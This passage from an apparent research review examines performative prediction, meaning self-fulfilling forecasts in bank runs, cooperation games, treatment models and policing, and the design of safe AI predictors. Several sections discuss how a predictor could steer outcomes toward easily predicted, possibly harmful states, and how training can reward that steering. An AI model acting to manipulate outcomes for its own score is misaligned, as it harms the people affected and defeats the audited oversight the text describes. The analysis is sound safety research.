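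With β = γ = 1, the loss can be rewritten as ½(θ − z)² − ½z². The first term is a squared error, which is zero at the stable point because the model matches the data exactly there. The second term lowers the loss when data values are large, however well the model describes them. The stable model has the highest performative risk only because its data are small. Whether this is a bad result depends on whether anyone wanted the data to be large.

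### Predictors that their own data cannot refute

In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) describes a stable predictor as one whose optimality nobody can refute using the data it produces. He shows that developers can always find such predictors efficiently when forecasts affect people's outcomes but not the features used to make the forecasts.

His standard of accuracy is multicalibration, which requires forecasts to match outcomes on average, both overall and within many overlapping groups of people and ranges of forecasts. For yes-or-no outcomes, this is equivalent to passing a set of statistical tests designed to distinguish the real outcomes from outcomes drawn at random using the forecast probabilities.

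The method starts with an existing online algorithm that stays calibrated even when an adversary picks each outcome after seeing the forecast. The developer runs it for n rounds and keeps the prediction rule from every round. To make a new forecast, the final predictor picks one of those rules at random. Its error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, about as fast as in ordinary learning.

Earlier convergence results required people's reactions to change smoothly with the forecast, which excluded common cases such as a school whose counselors give extra attention to every student below a fixed score. Perdomo's result has no such requirement. He also proves that, for yes-or-no outcomes and squared error, a predictor that passes a suitable set of these tests is performatively stable.

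He then shows that such a predictor may be of little use. In his example, announcing a probability of 50% or less makes the true probability one percentage point higher than the forecast, and announcing anything above 50% makes it one point lower, so no single forecast matches the true probability. But a predictor that switches at random between 50% and a number just above it is right on average, and the smaller the gap between its two forecasts, the harder it is to detect a fault with any test that varies continuously with the forecast.

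This predictor's squared loss is about 0.25, the highest possible in the example. Always announcing 0% would give a loss of 0.01, because the event would then happen only 1% of the time, and always announcing 100% would give the same loss.

The mechanism resembles the perverse donor's. If the reaction to each forecast made an almost impossible event one percentage point more likely than forecast, a forecaster who began at 0% and kept retraining would announce 1%, then 2%, and reach 50% after fifty rounds. In each round, the data would support the new forecast better than the previous one.

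Perdomo concludes that a good predictor must actively steer the data as well as forecast accurately. Aiming for stability is meant to be safer because it prevents this steering.

### High loss and harm

That conclusion assumes that a lower loss means a better outcome. But a forecast of 50% for the coin toss before a football match also has a squared loss of 0.25, and it harms nobody. The loss is high because the event is uncertain, and people are often content for events to be uncertain.

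Suppose the event in Perdomo's example is a bank failure. The stable predictor leaves the bank with about a 50% chance of failing. Announcing 0% would cut this to 1%, which would be much better for depositors. Announcing 100% would raise it to 99%, and the predictor's loss would be just as low. So the stable predictor's high loss shows that other forecasts would make the event more predictable, but not that they would leave people better off.

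Low loss can also coincide with serious harm. *Performative Prediction on Games and Mechanism Design* (Góis, Mofakhami and colleagues, 2025) studies a game in which the most accurate forecast can be one of collective failure.

The game is a collective risk dilemma, which economists use to model problems such as containing a pandemic. Each member of a group has some money and can pay part of it to cooperate. If enough members cooperate, everyone keeps the rest of their money; otherwise, each risks losing everything. A purely self-interested player cooperates only when the group is exactly one cooperator short. A predictor announces what each player will do, and the players use the announcement to decide whether to cooperate.

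Take a group of 20 people that needs ten cooperators, with the costs that Góis and colleagues use in their simulations. Cooperating costs a fifth of a player's money, and failure brings a 40% chance of losing all of it. Suppose everyone trusts the forecast, and the predictor is retrained after each round on what the players did. The result depends on how many cooperators the first forecast names (worked out here from the rules of the game):

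- If it names ten, each of them sees that the group needs them, so they cooperate. The other ten see that the group already has enough and keep their money. The forecast comes true.
- If it names nine, the other eleven each expect to be the missing tenth cooperator, so all eleven cooperate. The nine who were named expect only eight others to cooperate, so they don't. The next forecast names eleven, nobody thinks they are needed, and cooperation collapses.
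- If it names any other number, nobody cooperates. The next forecast is zero, which comes true from then on.

Only one of the 21 possible numbers leads to success, so if all are equally likely, the group fails about 95% of the time. Góis and colleagues prove a general version of this result for groups in which everyone's choice affects everyone else. They show that retraining settles within two steps and that, for a broad family of random first forecasts, the probability that nobody cooperates approaches one as the group grows.

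Both final forecasts are perfectly accurate. The group keeps the equivalent of 18 players' starting money if ten players cooperate, and can expect to keep the equivalent of 12 if none do. A group with nine cooperators would do even worse, at 10.2, but a forecast of nine doesn't come true. So nobody cooperating is the worst outcome possible under an accurate forecast.

The theorem assumes complete trust and perfectly self-interested players, so Góis and colleagues also simulated less idealized cases. In networks where a few people have many connections and each person's group consists of their neighbors, retraining often made the forecasts cycle instead of settle. In larger networks, cooperation was low most of the time.

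Góis and colleagues then trained neural networks as predictors for groups of 20 people over 20 rounds. Trust in a network rose or fell with its past accuracy. The networks trained for accuracy led to very little cooperation unless success required only 20% or 30% of each group to cooperate. Networks trained to raise welfare achieved more cooperation but were less accurate.

These later simulations cover only situations where people wouldn't have cooperated without a forecast. They therefore show accurate predictors failing to help, which is less serious than destroying existing cooperation.

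### Treatment decisions

In medicine, a prediction can make people worse off than they were before. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) studies models that predict patients' outcomes and that doctors then use to decide whom to treat.

In the paper's main example, a medical center wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer because the treatment has side effects. It decides to treat only the patients a model predicts will live longest. The model, trained on past records, correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumors die sooner. But fast-growing tumors also respond better to radiotherapy, so the center stops treating the patients who would benefit and continues to treat those who wouldn't.

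The example has no numbers, so the ones here are invented to illustrate the effect. Suppose half the patients have slow-growing tumors, and the center treats only patients whose predicted chance of surviving six months is above 50%.

| Tumor type | Survival when everyone was treated | Treated under the new policy? | Survival under the new policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing | 60% | Yes | 60% |
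| Fast-growing | 40% | No | 20% |

Overall survival falls from 50% to 40%, yet the model seems to improve. Medical researchers often judge such models by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient who survived had a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting half. Here the AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because withholding treatment has widened the gap between the two groups.

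A calibration check, which compares predicted percentages with observed ones, would at first show that the model predicts 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumors when only 20% survive. If the center then retrains the model, it will predict 20%. This is still below the treatment threshold, so the policy stays the same and the forecast is correct from then on. The model is now stable and perfectly calibrated, but the patients still go without a treatment that would help them.

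van Amsterdam and colleagues prove what it would mean for calibration to remain unchanged. If the same model is calibrated on the historical data and also after deployment, then for every group of patients either the treatment didn't change or the treatment makes no difference. Such a model does no harm, but it does no good either, since using it has no effect on anyone's outcome. A hospital could use this result to rule out harm, but the same test would reject every model that saves lives. The theorem also offers no reassurance about a model that became stable through retraining, because such a model has to match only the newest data.

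Falling accuracy can be a good sign. If doctors give cholesterol-lowering drugs to patients with a high predicted risk of a heart attack, fewer of those patients will have one, and the model will seem less accurate. Van Amsterdam and colleagues list eight combinations of the old treatment policy, whether the predicted outcome is desirable, and whether the AUC rises or falls. Four are harmful, and the AUC rises in two of those and falls in the other two.

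In numerical experiments, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful models whose AUC rose by more than 0.1, without extreme treatment effects. The experiments used no patient data, and the theory assumes a single yes-or-no feature and a hospital that previously treated either everyone or no one. The results show that accurate models can be harmful under ordinary conditions, but not how common such models are. To find out whether a particular model helps, the researchers recommend a trial that gives the model to some randomly chosen caregivers and compares their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients.

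*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a similar invented case in which retraining makes the forecast worse for later patients. A model trained on records from 2015 to 2020 gives a 9% chance of survival to a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem cell transplant. Doctors reserve ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, for patients with at least a 10% chance, so the patient doesn't receive it and dies. Records from the following years contain many such deaths, so the observed survival rate for transplant patients falls further, and the retrained model learns the lower rate.

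### Data that a model selects

In the clinical examples, the model's forecasts change what happens to patients, but other feedback loops change only what gets recorded. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) reviews a classification that separates the two. A bank changes the outcome when its high interest rates cause defaults. If it has repayment records only for the applicants it approved, it has changed the data but not necessarily anyone's ability to repay.

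The best-known study of policing, *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017), falls into the latter category. It models a police force that sends one officer each day to one of two neighborhoods. The force chooses at random, but is more likely to pick the neighborhood with more recorded crime. If the officer finds a crime, it is added to that neighborhood's record, making the force more likely to send an officer there again.

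The true crime rates in the model never change. Suppose an officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to one neighborhood and 11% of visits to a second. Dividing patrols in proportion to these rates would send about 52% of them to the second. Ensign and colleagues prove that all patrols eventually go there, because more patrols lead to more recorded crimes, which lead to more patrols. The police then no longer collect any evidence about the first neighborhood.

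They repeated this in simulations based on two Oakland neighborhoods with estimated rates of 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents a day. Dividing patrols in proportion to these rates would have sent 56.7% to the first neighborhood, but the model converged on sending all of them there. Adding crimes reported by residents, with the same weight as those found by officers, reduced the error but didn't remove it. When they simulated PredPol, a commercial system that Los Angeles police used, its patrol shares varied widely from run to run and didn't settle at the right level.

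If the police stop visiting one of two neighborhoods, a forecast that all recorded crime will occur in the other comes true. The forecast is stable in that it fits the data the model produces, but it is false as a forecast of actual crime. So the study is better evidence that stability can hide an error than that accurate forecasts do harm.

The remedies differ as well. Because the true crime rates stay the same, Ensign and colleagues can correct the data by discarding a larger share of the records from neighborhoods that police visit more. If one of two neighborhoods gets 90% of patrols, the police discard 90% of the crime records from there and 10% of those from the other. In simulations, this correction moved patrols toward the true proportions of crime. It depends on officers and residents recording crime at rates that match the true ones, which Ensign and colleagues acknowledge is doubtful.

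No reweighting of this kind would help the radiotherapy patients. Their records are accurate, and they show that the patients died sooner.

### Whether an optimal predictor would do better

Defenders of stability can reply that an optimal predictor minimizes loss, not harm, so optimality is no better a reason than stability to consider a predictor safe. Most of the examples support this reply.

The perverse donor gives nothing to a charity that forecasts accurately. A predictor that accounts for its own influence would also forecast zero, because only that forecast has no error. In the game, Góis and colleagues find that the most accurate predictor for three people in a chain would forecast that nobody cooperates. This forecast is always right, so people's trust in it approaches 100% while the group continues to fail.

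Under the invented figures for the radiotherapy patients, if the model forecasts 20% survival for those with fast-growing tumors, the center withholds treatment and the expected squared loss is 0.16. The center would treat these patients only if the model forecast more than 50% survival. Since 40% of them would then survive, the expected loss would be above 0.25. The optimal forecast is therefore 20%, the same as the stable one.

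If the center instead treated everyone with a predicted chance of survival above 30%, aiming for stability would do better than aiming for optimality. The 40% forecast learned from past records would keep the treatment in place and come true, with a loss of 0.24. A forecast of 20% would also come true, because the center would stop the treatment. Retraining from the historical data would leave the forecast at 40%, though a different starting point could lead to 20%. An optimal predictor would choose 20% wherever it started, because untreated patients' deaths are easier to predict.

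The reply is weaker when the loss measures something people care about. Miller and colleagues describe performative risk as the loss the decision maker experiences, and Perdomo notes that a loss can reward particular outcomes as well as accurate forecasts. If a bank's loss is the money it loses on bad loans, a stable model with the highest performative risk is a failure for the bank, and an optimal model would lose less money. Borrowers might still be worse off under the optimal model, because their welfare isn't part of the bank's loss.

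The reply also only compares the two aims. Even if an optimal model failed to protect patients, that wouldn't make a stable model safe or give a hospital a reason to trust it with treatment decisions. Aiming for accuracy isn't a neutral choice either. Fybish and Susnjak report a philosophical dispute, set out by Khosrowi in 2023, over whether to judge models that influence what they predict by their consequences or to correct for that influence so that they stay accurate. Khosrowi finds both approaches unsatisfactory. Judging models by their consequences can let people's values undermine the forecasts' credibility, while correcting for influence can give up the good a forecast might have done.

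## Several stable points, and what decides between them

In the bank-run example of Oesterheld and colleagues, a forecast can come true at 10%, 60% or 90%, so a newspaper that wants to be accurate still has to decide which accurate forecast to print. If it announces the probability p, the probability of a run becomes

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

The product is zero at the three fixed points. It is positive between 10% and 60%, where a run is less likely than the newspaper announced, and negative between 60% and 90%, where a run is more likely than announced.

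Retraining replaces each forecast with the run probability that followed it. If a forecast is one point away from a fixed point, the next forecast is about f′(p) points away, where f′(p) is the slope of f at the fixed point. The slope is 0.4 at 10%, 1.225 at 60% and 0.64 at 90%, so small errors shrink near 10% and 90% but grow near 60%. Retraining reaches 10% from any start below 60%, and 90% from any start above it. The table shows how retraining changes two forecasts that start ten points apart (slopes and table values calculated from the formula).

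| Number of refits | Forecast that starts at 55% | Forecast that starts at 65% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45.4% | 72.1% |
| 10 | 22.3% | 82.7% |
| 15 | 10.4% | 88.7% |

A forecast of 60% meets the definition of stability, as the other two do, but retraining stays there only if it starts at exactly 60% and never makes an error.

A predictor that aims for optimality chooses the same forecast wherever it starts. Under squared error, its best forecast is 100%. A run then has a 94.6% chance and the expected loss is 0.054, compared with 0.09 at either 10% or 90% (again by arithmetic). The best forecast at the low end of the scale is about 3%, which leaves an 8% chance of a run and a loss of 0.078. The predictor makes a run likely because readers' reactions happen to make the outcome more certain after a high forecast than after a low one. Under the logarithmic score, the best forecast is also high,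 at about 97%, and the probability of a run is about 94%.

A defender of stability can point out that the optimal predictor in this example makes a run almost certain to lower its loss by 0.024. A critic can reply that a predictor that aims at stability and starts at 65% ends up with a 90% chance of a run, and that aiming at stability does not favor 10% over 90%.

### Whether an arbitrary choice is safer than an optimized one

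Oesterheld and colleagues think that leaving the choice of fixed point to accidents of training could be safer than optimizing it, and the bank example seems to support this. If the starting forecast is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100%, retraining leads to a forecast of 10% in 60% of cases and 90% in the other 40%. The average chance of a run is then 42%, far below the 94.6% that the optimal predictor causes.

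But suppose depositors are more nervous, so that the dividing line is at 40% instead of 60% and the reaction function is a mirror image of the original. The optimal forecast is now 0%, which gives a 5.4% chance of a run. Retraining from a random start reaches a forecast of 90% in 60% of cases, and the average chance of a run is 58%. Averaged over the two cases, retraining from a random start and optimizing both give a 50% chance of a run.

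An arbitrary choice among stable points isn't safer merely because nobody optimized it. The argument also needs the premise that highly predictable outcomes tend to be worse than typical ones. If predictability is unrelated to harm, selecting for it will find good outcomes as often as bad ones.

That premise is plausible in some settings. An announcement can often make a failure nearly certain, but it can rarely do the same for a success. A bank can't survive if all its depositors leave, but it can still fail for other reasons if they all stay. Outcomes were also easier to predict for the untreated radiotherapy patients than for the treated ones. But a very safe bank is easy to predict too, so whether predictability and harm go together has to be checked for each kind of question.

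Proponents of the arbitrary choice also need most starting points to lead somewhere safe, and this can fail even when most fixed points are safe. In the cooperation game of Góis and colleagues, a group of 20 people needs ten cooperators to succeed. Any forecast that names exactly ten people as cooperators comes true, and there are 184,756 such forecasts. The only other fixed point is the forecast that nobody cooperates, so almost every fixed point is a success. Yet if the first forecast is equally likely to be any list of names, retraining ends in failure about 82% of the time (calculated from the rules of the game).

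If one question in ten ends at a harmful fixed point, a system that answers 20 unrelated questions has an 88% chance of causing at least one harmful outcome. A developer who relies on arbitrary selection therefore needs harmful fixed points to be very rare if the system will answer many questions. If most fixed points are harmful, the system's lack of a motive for choosing them does little to make it safer.

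In practice, the starting point is usually near the historical rate, because predictors are trained on past records. If 2% of banks suffered runs in those records, retraining leads to the 10% fixed point, but if the records come from a panic in which most banks suffered runs, it leads to the 90% one. Aiming for stability thus tends to preserve the conditions in which the predictor was trained. This is reassuring in quiet times but helps little in a crisis, when a calming forecast could do the most good.

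Chance also matters when the forecast is near the dividing line. Suppose the current forecast is 55% and the newspaper refits it to the records of 100 similar banks. On average, 53.8% of them will have suffered runs, but because of sampling error, the new forecast has about a 9% chance of exceeding 60%. From there, retraining would move the forecast toward 90%.

### How the search for a fixed point selects outcomes

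A search procedure favors some fixed points over others even if nobody designed it to. Retraining settles only where people's reactions dampen small errors, which is why it doesn't settle at 60% in the bank example. It also settles faster where people react less. Shrinking an error to a hundredth of its size takes six refits near 10% and eleven near 90%. If a developer ran the search from many starting points and kept the first forecast to settle, they would tend to get 10%. With the more nervous depositors, they would tend to get the forecast that leads to a run.

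Fixed points where people no longer react are the easiest to reach in this sense. Some are harmless, as when a forecast is irrelevant. In others, people have lost the ability to respond, as when a bank has already closed.

Jobst Heitzig, in the preprint *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, regards leaving the choice among self-fulfilling answers open as the danger. A capable system could learn to exploit whatever rule a predictor uses to make that choice. For example, it might come to prefer worlds that are easier to predict. His disagreement with Oesterheld and colleagues is narrower than it looks. The predictor has little to choose if people outside it set the starting point and run a simple retraining procedure. But if it searches for fixed points internally, its choice may not be arbitrary even when it looks that way from outside.

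The search also can't be exhaustive for large models. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) proves that once a predictor's influence exceeds the level at which retraining is guaranteed to converge, finding even an approximately stable model is in general as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium. Nobody knows an efficient method for that. A developer would then have to rely on shortcuts, and these would help determine which stable model results.

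Choosing at random among several models avoids this difficulty. Such a lottery is stable if no single model would have done better on the pooled data that the lottery produces. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, show that if the loss is convex, a developer can efficiently find a stable lottery, however people react to the models.

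This makes stability easier to achieve but creates even more stable points to choose from. Suppose the newspaper flips a coin each time to decide whether to print 10% or 90%. Its average loss is 0.09, while any single forecast would have an average loss of at least 0.25 on the pooled data, because half of the banks suffer runs. The coin flip is therefore stable, and so is every other lottery over the three fixed points (worked out from the definition).

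### Limiting influence until one fixed point is left

One way to settle the choice in advance is to make sure there is only one fixed point. A continuous reaction function has exactly one if its slope is always below 1, meaning that the event's probability rises by less than one point for each point added to the forecast. A second fixed point would require the probability to change by as much as the forecast between the two points. If the slope also stays safely above −1, retraining converges to the single fixed point from any start. A steeper negative slope, as with drivers who overreact to traffic forecasts, can make the forecasts swing back and forth past the fixed point.

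In the bank example, the slope reaches 1.245 at a forecast of about 53%. Suppose the newspaper loses some of its readers, so that the run probability is three quarters f(p) and one quarter what it would have been without a forecast. The slope then never exceeds 0.94, and only one fixed point remains. If the bank would have had a 20% chance of a run without a forecast, the fixed point is 13.9%. If it would have had a 70% chance, the fixed point is 76.7%. (These figures are arithmetic on an invented change to the example.)

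When the predictor's influence is limited, the bank's underlying condition therefore determines the outcome. Only one fixed point remains, so the predictor cannot exploit a choice between several, but that point can still be bad.

The user may not know enough to make sure that the single fixed point is safe. Oesterheld and colleagues assume that the predictor knows the reaction function and the user doesn't. To learn how depositors would react to a forecast of 70%, the newspaper would have to publish that forecast, which could cause the run it was trying to avoid. It could ask the predictor instead, but then it would be trusting the predictor on the point it needs to check.

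Weak influence is also uncommon in some important settings. Farina and Perdomo point out that decisions often depend on thresholds, as when doctors treat every patient whose predicted risk is above a set level. A tiny change in the forecast can then make the outcome jump. There may be several fixed points or none, even if people hardly react to forecasts elsewhere on the scale.

A developer might try to get around a predictor's strong influence on outcomes by changing the loss. Machine-learning researchers often add a regularization penalty, which discourages extreme models and makes retraining less sensitive to new data. But Anagnostides and colleagues warn that extra regularization can eliminate the meaningful equilibria. Oesterheld and colleagues also point out that a regularized scoring rule is no longer proper, so it stops rewarding honest forecasts even for events the predictor can't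 influence.

Both problems appear if the newspaper adds a penalty of 0.25 × (p − ½)² to the squared error. Each refit then sets the forecast a fifth of the way from the observed run rate toward 50%. The penalty replaces retraining's three accurate resting points with a single one at 28.5%, which is inaccurate because the chance of a run after that forecast is 23.1%.

An optimal predictor's forecast can also be very far from the fixed point when there is only one. Oesterheld and colleagues construct a case in which an event has a 2.4% chance of happening if the forecast is 0%. Each percentage point added to the forecast raises that chance by 0.97 points, until the chance levels off at 80%. The only fixed point is 80%, but the optimal forecast under squared error is 0%, with a loss of 0.024 compared with 0.16 at the fixed point (calculated from the construction).

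If the event were a disaster, the optimal predictor would be better. It forecasts 0% and would leave the risk at 2.4%, while retraining from that same forecast would slowly raise the risk toward 80%, covering about half the distance in the first 23 refits. So having a unique fixed point counts toward safety only if we also judge, independently, that the point is acceptable.

### Selection by audited rules outside the predictor

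Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, allow several fixed points to exist but take the choice away from the predictor. Their proposed system has a Predictor, which is a model trained on a fixed dataset, and a Scaffold, which is separate code that decides what to publish. (Whether the Predictor would remain indifferent to its influence is a separate question.)

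For a given question, the Scaffold tests a candidate forecast q by querying the Predictor for the probability of the event if the system published q. The candidate passes if the Predictor also returns q. This is the fixed-point condition f(q) = q, with the Predictor's estimate in place of the true reaction function. If no candidate passes, the Scaffold can publish one that comes close.

If several candidates pass, the Scaffold has to choose by explicit criteria that people can audit. Bengio and colleagues accept criteria such as calibration on the fixed dataset, performance on fixed tests, and how closely a candidate meets the fixed-point condition. They also allow the Scaffold to prefer the candidate with the lowest predicted probability of a harmful event that the designers specify. If that event is a bank run, the Scaffold would choose a candidate that predicts a 10% chance over candidates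 that predict 60% and 90%.

A further check, the Guardrail, compares publishing a forecast with publishing nothing. It withholds the forecast if publication would raise the log-odds of harm by at least a set threshold. Take a threshold of 0.5, chosen here for illustration:

- If a run has a 20% chance without a forecast, publishing 10% lowers the risk, so the forecast passes. Publishing 60% or 90% would raise the log-odds by 1.8 or 3.6, so the Guardrail would block either one.
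- If a run has only a 5% chance without a forecast, publishing 10% raises the log-odds by 0.75. The Guardrail blocks all three accurate forecasts, and the bank is better off for it.

Unlike arbitrary selection, this method can favor an outcome because it is safe. It also steers outcomes, since the system chooses which accurate forecast to publish based on the forecasts' effects. Bengio and colleagues accept this, but they want any such agency to be in code that people can inspect, and nothing in training to reward the Predictor for the choice.

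But not all of the criteria they list solve the problem. Every exact fixed point meets the fixed-point condition equally well, so if the Scaffold broke ties by closeness to that condition, small estimation errors would determine which one it picked. Calibration on old data may not separate the candidates either, because they all come from the same Predictor. An auditor could confirm that the Scaffold had followed its rule without learning whether the rule led to a good result.

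Predicted harm does distinguish the candidates, but someone has to define harm. Bengio and colleagues call this a very difficult normative question that they don't resolve, though they argue the definition needn't be perfect for their purposes. Most people would agree that a bank run should be avoided. But when the forecast is about an election or a company's share price, different fixed points would benefit different people, and a rule based only on avoiding catastrophes might not choose between them.

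The harm estimates also come from the Predictor itself. If it wrongly predicts how people would respond to a forecast, the error can affect both the list of candidates and their ranking, and the Scaffold has no independent source for correcting it. Ordinary data may not help much, because they show what happened after the published forecast, not what would have happened after the alternatives. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating small artificial situations in which predictions influence outcomes and adding the results to the training data. It is an open question how well lessons from these situations would carry over to a real panic.

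Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that many individually acceptable forecasts could add up to a larger effect, so a developer who checks each forecast separately would also have to check the whole series. They also assume that publishing nothing is the cautious choice. During a panic, silence from a newspaper that normally publishes forecasts might alarm depositors, in which case the Guardrail would need a different baseline.

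### Reporting a set of probabilities

Heitzig proposes that the predictor report a set of probabilities, such as "between 10% and 20%", instead of choosing one. This raises the question of what it means for a set to come true.

In his main example, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed. Her investors will also read the answer, which affects how much money they provide and how hard everyone works. Forecasts of 10%, 80% and 90% would each be accurate if given, though 80% is precarious, as 60% is for the bank. Whichever forecast the predictor gives will influence the founder's future, and her question provides no basis for choosing among them.

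Heitzig rejects the obvious definition of a self-consistent set as too weak. It requires only that announcing the set leads to a probability inside it. The set containing only 10% and the set containing only 90% would both qualify, so the predictor would still have to choose between them. The full range from 0 to 100% would also always qualify, although announcing it would give the founder no information.

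His own definition takes account of readers who act on only part of the answer. Write C for the announced set and f(C′) for the probability of success if the predictor had announced the set C′. Then C is strongly self-consistent if

C = { f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C }

where C′ ranges over every subset of C, including C itself and the empty set. The equation makes two demands. However a reader narrows down the answer, the resulting probability must still be in C. And every probability in C must be one that some such reading would bring about, so the set can't include values that no reading would produce.

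The empty set stands for giving no answer, so every strongly self-consistent set must contain the baseline, which is the probability of success without an answer. This requirement also makes it possible to build the smallest such set step by step. The procedure starts with the empty set, adds the baseline, then adds the reaction to announcing the baseline alone, and continues by adding the reactions to all subsets of what it has collected so far.

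At each step, enlarging the set can add reactions but not remove them. A theorem by Bronisław Knaster and Alfred Tarski guarantees that operations with this property have a least fixed point, here a strongly self-consistent set that lies inside all the others. Heitzig proposes that the predictor always report this set. If the question isn't performative, the set contains a single number, the ordinary forecast.

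In his numerical version of the startup example, the baseline is 40%. If the founder hears a forecast of 40%, her chance falls to about 31%, and if she hears 31%, it falls to about 23% (calculated from his formula). The smallest self-consistent set covers everything from 10% to about 26%, and scattered points up to 40%. It contains neither 80% nor 90%, because the baseline is below the 80% dividing line and the procedure never crosses that line.

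The scattered points would be awkward to report, so Heitzig also considers a version that allows only intervals. In this version, the smallest self-consistent interval runs from the baseline to the fixed point that retraining would reach from there, provided two conditions hold. The reaction to a single number must be continuous and never fall as the number rises, and the reaction to an announced range must stay within the range of reactions to the numbers in it.

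Suppose depositors' reactions to ranges meet the second condition. The newspaper would print "10% to 20%" if the bank has a 20% chance of a run without a forecast, and "70% to 90%" if it has a 70% chance. Neither interval depends on how predictable the outcome is or on anything else that would give the predictor a reason to steer the outcome.

The baseline still determines which side of the dividing line the interval falls on. With a baseline of 59%, the newspaper would print "10% to 59%", and with 61%, "61% to 90%". Heitzig argues that the fixed points on the other side can be left out because someone who starts from the baseline and keeps asking for updated forecasts would never reach them. But a depositor who reads "70% to 90%" might want to know that a forecast of 10% would also have come true.

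A second version treats all the fixed points alike by reporting the smallest self-consistent set that contains the baseline and all of them. For the startup, this is the interval from 10% to 90%. Under the same conditions, it would be the same for the bank, whichever of the two baselines applied. This answer gives little information about what will happen. Heitzig leaves open which version is better, so the designers would have to decide.

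The predictor also needs to know how people would react to answers it has never given. The general version requires their reactions to every possible subset of an answer, and even a set of ten numbers has 1,024 subsets. The interval result requires only reactions to single numbers, but it depends on the condition about ranges. Heitzig's own startup example violates that condition, since ambiguity unsettles the founder and pulls her chance back toward 40%. The preprint contains proofs and an invented example, but no tests on a trained predictor or on human readers.

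Intervals could still be useful within a system like that of Bengio and colleagues. If the system may publish only when the risk of harm is below 15%, an estimate of "10% to 20%" shows that the risk could be on either side of the limit, and the system could refer the decision to a person. A point estimate of 12% would hide that uncertainty.

### Who ends up deciding

The table shows what the newspaper would print under each approach, with the original reaction function except where its influence is limited.

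| Approach | 20% chance of a run without a forecast | 70% chance of a run without a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality, squared error | 100% | 100% |
| Retraining, starting from the chance without a forecast | 10% | 90% |
| Influence limited to three quarters | 13.9% | 76.7% |
| Fixed point with the lowest predicted harm | 10% | 10% |
| Smallest self-consistent interval | 10% to 20% | 70% to 90% |

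When the bank is already in trouble, only the harm rule steers depositors away from a run. It also changes the outcome more than any other approach in the table, cutting the chance of a run from 70% to 10%. Someone who values stability because it leaves events alone would have to object to this, even though the forecast is accurate and the bank probably survives. Accepting it means relying on the people who defined harm and on the Predictor's estimate of how depositors will react.

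## How training and selection can reward steering after all

Many common ways of training and choosing models reward forecasts for their effects on the world, even if the developer wants a stable predictor. They compare forecasts by how well each one scored against the outcomes that followed it. If a forecast made its event more certain, part of its score comes from that effect. A newspaper that instead retrains its bank forecasts on the latest records doesn't reward any forecast for its effect on depositors.

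### Where the derivative sits

Suppose the fundraising forecaster announces p, the campaign succeeds or fails, and training adjusts the forecaster using the score. Training can work from the slope of each observed score or from the slope of the average score. If it takes the slope of each observed score and then averages over successes and failures, it follows

f(p)·S′(p, 1) + (1 − f(p))·S′(p, 0)

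where S′ is the rate at which the score changes with the forecast. If it takes the slope of the average score, f(p) also varies with p, which adds a third term:

f(p)·S′(p, 1) + (1 − f(p))·S′(p, 0) + f′(p)·[S(p, 1) − S(p, 0)]

This third term, the steering term, is the forecast's influence times the difference between the predictor's score when the event happens and its score when it doesn't. Under squared error, a 60% forecast has a loss of 0.16 if the campaign succeeds and 0.36 if it fails, so the term pushes the forecast up.

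Stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of supervised learning, leaves this term out because it takes the slope of each observed score. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner review a proof that it converges to the stable model even if the developer deploys a new version after every observation. The proof requires the model's influence to be as weak as ordinary retraining requires.

Policy gradients, a family of reinforcement learning methods, lead to the optimum instead. They vary the forecast at random and make the forecasts that scored well more likely. Suppose training tries 55% and 65% in the fundraising example. The campaign succeeds 58% of the time after the lower forecast and 62% after the higher one, so both are off by three points. But the expected loss is 0.2445 for the lower forecast and 0.2365 for the higher one, so training raises the forecast. The developer doesn't have to calculate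 f′(p), because the outcomes already reflect the forecast's influence.

Oesterheld and colleagues describe the same result for a learned Q-function, which estimates the average score for each possible forecast. With enough trials, each estimate approaches the average score that forecast actually gets, including the forecast's effect on the outcome. In the fundraising example, a forecast of 80% would have the highest estimated score.

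These methods reward steering only if different forecasts lead to different outcomes during training, and for language models they often don't. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common policy-gradient method, generates several answers to the same question and rewards each one relative to the group's average. If a developer publishes one forecast from the group and scores the whole group on the resulting event, every forecast is scored against the same outcome, which the published forecast has influenced. Under squared error, the steering term then cancels and training moves toward the fixed point. This follows from the loss formula if people react linearly, the forecasts are spread symmetrically around their average, and training subtracts the group average without rescaling the rewards. The steering term would return if each forecast went to a separate audience and produced its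 own outcome.

### What the published forecasting models are rewarded for

In 2025 and 2026, several groups used reinforcement learning to train language models to forecast. Most of them used questions whose answers were already known. A forecast can't change an event that is over, so rewards based on these questions can't favor steering, whichever learning rule the developer uses.

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on prediction-market questions. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *FutureWorld* that this training used more than 110,000 resolved questions, with the negative Brier loss as the reward. They also report that Jeen and colleagues used a Brier reward and about 10,000 resolved questions to train a much larger model.

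Later systems also train on past events, but they try to limit the model to information available before each event. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, restrict the model to information from before the outcome and reward it with a proper scoring rule. Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, let the model search the web during training, but filter out anything published after each question's cutoff date. They used GRPO with a Brier reward on more than 2,100 resolved questions. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) generates its training questions from daily news, so the answers were presumably also public before training.

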